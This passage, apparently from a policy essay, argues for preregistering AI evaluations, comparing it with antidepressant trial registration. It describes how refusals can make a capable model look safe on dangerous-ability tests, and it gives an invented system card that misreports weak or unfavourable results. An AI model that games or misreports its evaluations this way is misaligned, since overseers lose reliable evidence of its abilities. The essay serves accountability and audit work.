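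Other proposals address academic research. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require registration and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tested. AI venues did not require registration when *Reproducibility* (2025) argued for a mandate. Such rules would do little to constrain developers, who can release system cards without a journal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register research plans with an authority, and suggests automating the process to make it faster than the FDA's. This proposal is meant to stop forbidden research, but the same process could timestamp evaluation plans.

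### When finding nothing is good news

A drug company wants its trial to show that the drug works. If the trial is too small or badly run, the drug will probably fail to beat placebo, which hurts the company. An AI developer, by contrast, usually benefits when a test for dangerous abilities finds nothing. A weak test can therefore help the developer in the same way that hiding a failed trial helped a drug company, even if every number in the system card is accurate.

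Suppose that a developer will treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least 20 of 40 laboratory problems. The model can solve 60 percent of the problems it attempts, but its safety training makes it refuse a share $r$ of them. If refusals count as failures, the chance that the model looks safe is

$$P(\text{fewer than 20 solved}) = \sum_{x=0}^{19}\binom{40}{x}q^x(1-q)^{40-x}, \qquad q = 0.6\,(1-r)$$

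This is about 7 percent with no refusals, and it rises to 87 percent if the model refuses a third of the problems. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, and someone who got around the refusals could use all of it.

A developer can also bias a test toward finding danger. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some tests of GPT-6 Astra, so that declining to answer would not make the model look incapable. In the example, this would cut the chance of the model looking safe to about 1 in 2,000. It could also make a harmless model look dangerous, but that is usually the less serious mistake in a safety test.

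Refusals are only one reason a test can be weak. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers sometimes report only on models with safeguards in place, which may look much less dangerous than they would if someone broke the safeguards. A test can also be too easy to show a difference between two models, as was the version of the virology test on which o3 appeared no better than o1.

Some drug trials guarded against uninformative results by including an older drug known to work. AI testers could likewise run each test on a model, or a group of people, already known to have the dangerous ability. If that model or group also did badly, the new model's low score would not be reassuring. The EU code partly does this by requiring developers to compare a model's risks when its safeguards are on and when its abilities are fully drawn out.

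A register is less useful for dealing with tests that a developer never plans. A drug company has to run trials because it can't win approval without evidence that its drug works. An AI developer that avoids a thorough test has fewer bad results to report and may still release its model, so someone other than the developer would have to decide which tests are compulsory.

### Twenty evaluations and one system card

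In an invented example, a developer registers 20 evaluations of a model before running them. Twelve measure useful skills and eight test for dangerous abilities. After release, an independent reviewer applies the registered rules to the transcripts and gives each evaluation a verdict. "Favourable" means a good score on a skill or a convincing test that found no dangerous ability. "Questionable" means that the result was mixed or the test was too weak to tell. The auditor then looks for each evaluation in the system card.

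| Reviewer's verdict | Evaluations | Reported in agreement with the verdict | Reported as favourable, against the verdict | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 | 4 | 5 |

The three questionable results that the card presents as favourable all come from tests for dangerous abilities. The model refused many questions, and the card concludes that the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. The unfavourable result in the same column comes from a coding test. The developer had registered the first-attempt score, but the card gives the best score from eight attempts.

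The share of favourable results rises in two steps, as it did for antidepressants:

$$\frac{10}{20} = 50\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{9}{15} = 60\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{13}{15} = 87\%$$

The altered results matter more than the missing ones here, so an auditor who counted only missing evaluations would have overlooked most of the problem.

The card matches the reviewer's judgment on nine of the ten favourable results and two of the other ten, a risk ratio of 4.5. With so few evaluations, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.3 to 16. Ten cards with the same pattern would narrow it to roughly 3 to 7 if their evaluations were independent. Evaluations from the same company probably aren't independent, for the same reason that one drug company's publication decisions weren't.

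The auditor would also face Eli Lilly's objection about what counts as published. Suppose the card included two of the five missing evaluations only in an overall "safety score", much like the trials that appeared only in pooled articles. The auditor would find three evaluations missing if any appearance counts as published, but five if readers must be able to see each result. Guidance from UK AISI, the British testing institute, supports the stricter rule because it calls for evaluators to describe each evaluation separately.

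### Constant testing, changing models

Drug companies ran perhaps five or ten trials of an antidepressant, each lasting weeks. An AI developer can run an automated benchmark in an afternoon and repeat it throughout training. A developer that tests 200 successive versions of a model on 50 benchmarks will have 10,000 results, which is too many for a useful system card.

One solution is to log everything automatically and register only the evaluations that the developer will use to justify a release. The EU code already separates quick tests during development from the full assessment that must take place before a model goes on the market. An auditor could use the log to count how many attempts preceded a registered test.

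The model may also change after the test. A pill on sale contains the same drug as the pill in the trial, but a developer can retrain a model, add tools or rewrite its standing instructions days before release or long after it. The EU code requires an updated report when such a change undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. It also usually requires one every six months for a company's most capable models. An auditor would need a rule for results from earlier versions. It would be sensible to count them whenever the developer did not repeat the test on the released version, since otherwise a company could hide a bad result by making a small change to the model.

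Even with perfect records, an auditor could not calculate an AI equivalent of the 32 percent by which journals exaggerated the benefit of antidepressants. The antidepressant trials all compared a drug with placebo on similar depression scales, but AI evaluations have no placebo and no common scale. Increases in accuracy from 50 to 55 percent and from 90 to 95 percent are both five points, but the first multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.2 and the second by 2.1. Even tests on one subject, biological risk, are difficult to compare because developers use different methods and baselines, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The auditor could still count verdicts, as Rising and colleagues did for drugs of many kinds, and measure the gap between the registered and published scores on each benchmark.

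### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Registration may add little work for developers, because they have to write a test's code and settings before running it anyway, and software could file a copy automatically. They may still object that it would slow them down, since AI companies work to tight release schedules. Research cited in *Reproducibility* found that registration can lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers recommended it overall. Checking the entries may take more work than filing them. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to Soares, while the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under its rules for systemic risk, so a team of that size could probably check a sample of each company's evaluations, but not all of them.

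The need for secrecy is a stronger objection. A public list of planned tests could show competitors what a company is building. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test, and details of a biological evaluation could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent third party, which then states in the system card that it has seen them. A register could work similarly. The names and verdicts of most tests would become public after release, and the regulator would keep the dangerous contents confidential. The FDA handles trade secrets in much the same way.

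A company that doesn't trust the regulator with its plans could instead submit a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so the auditor could confirm that a plan was unaltered without the regulator having read it in advance. But a fingerprint can't prove that the company registered every test. To check that, an auditor would need access to the computing logs or a tip from an employee, and the AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

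Registration could also become a formality if companies file plans so vague that any result would fit them, or register hundreds of trivial tests to make their records look good. Medicine has had similar trouble with journals that don't enforce their own registration rules. The FDA's files were reliable because its staff read the protocols, reran the analyses and could refuse to approve a drug.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points at which developers make judgment calls, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Developers would have to explain their choice at each point. This would let the office compare companies and make it harder for a company to satisfy the rules by writing at length about whatever it prefers. The list would not uncover a missing evaluation, and a developer could answer with boilerplate. The office can ask for the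 transcripts behind an answer or run the test itself, and companies will have more reason to take the list seriously if it sometimes does.
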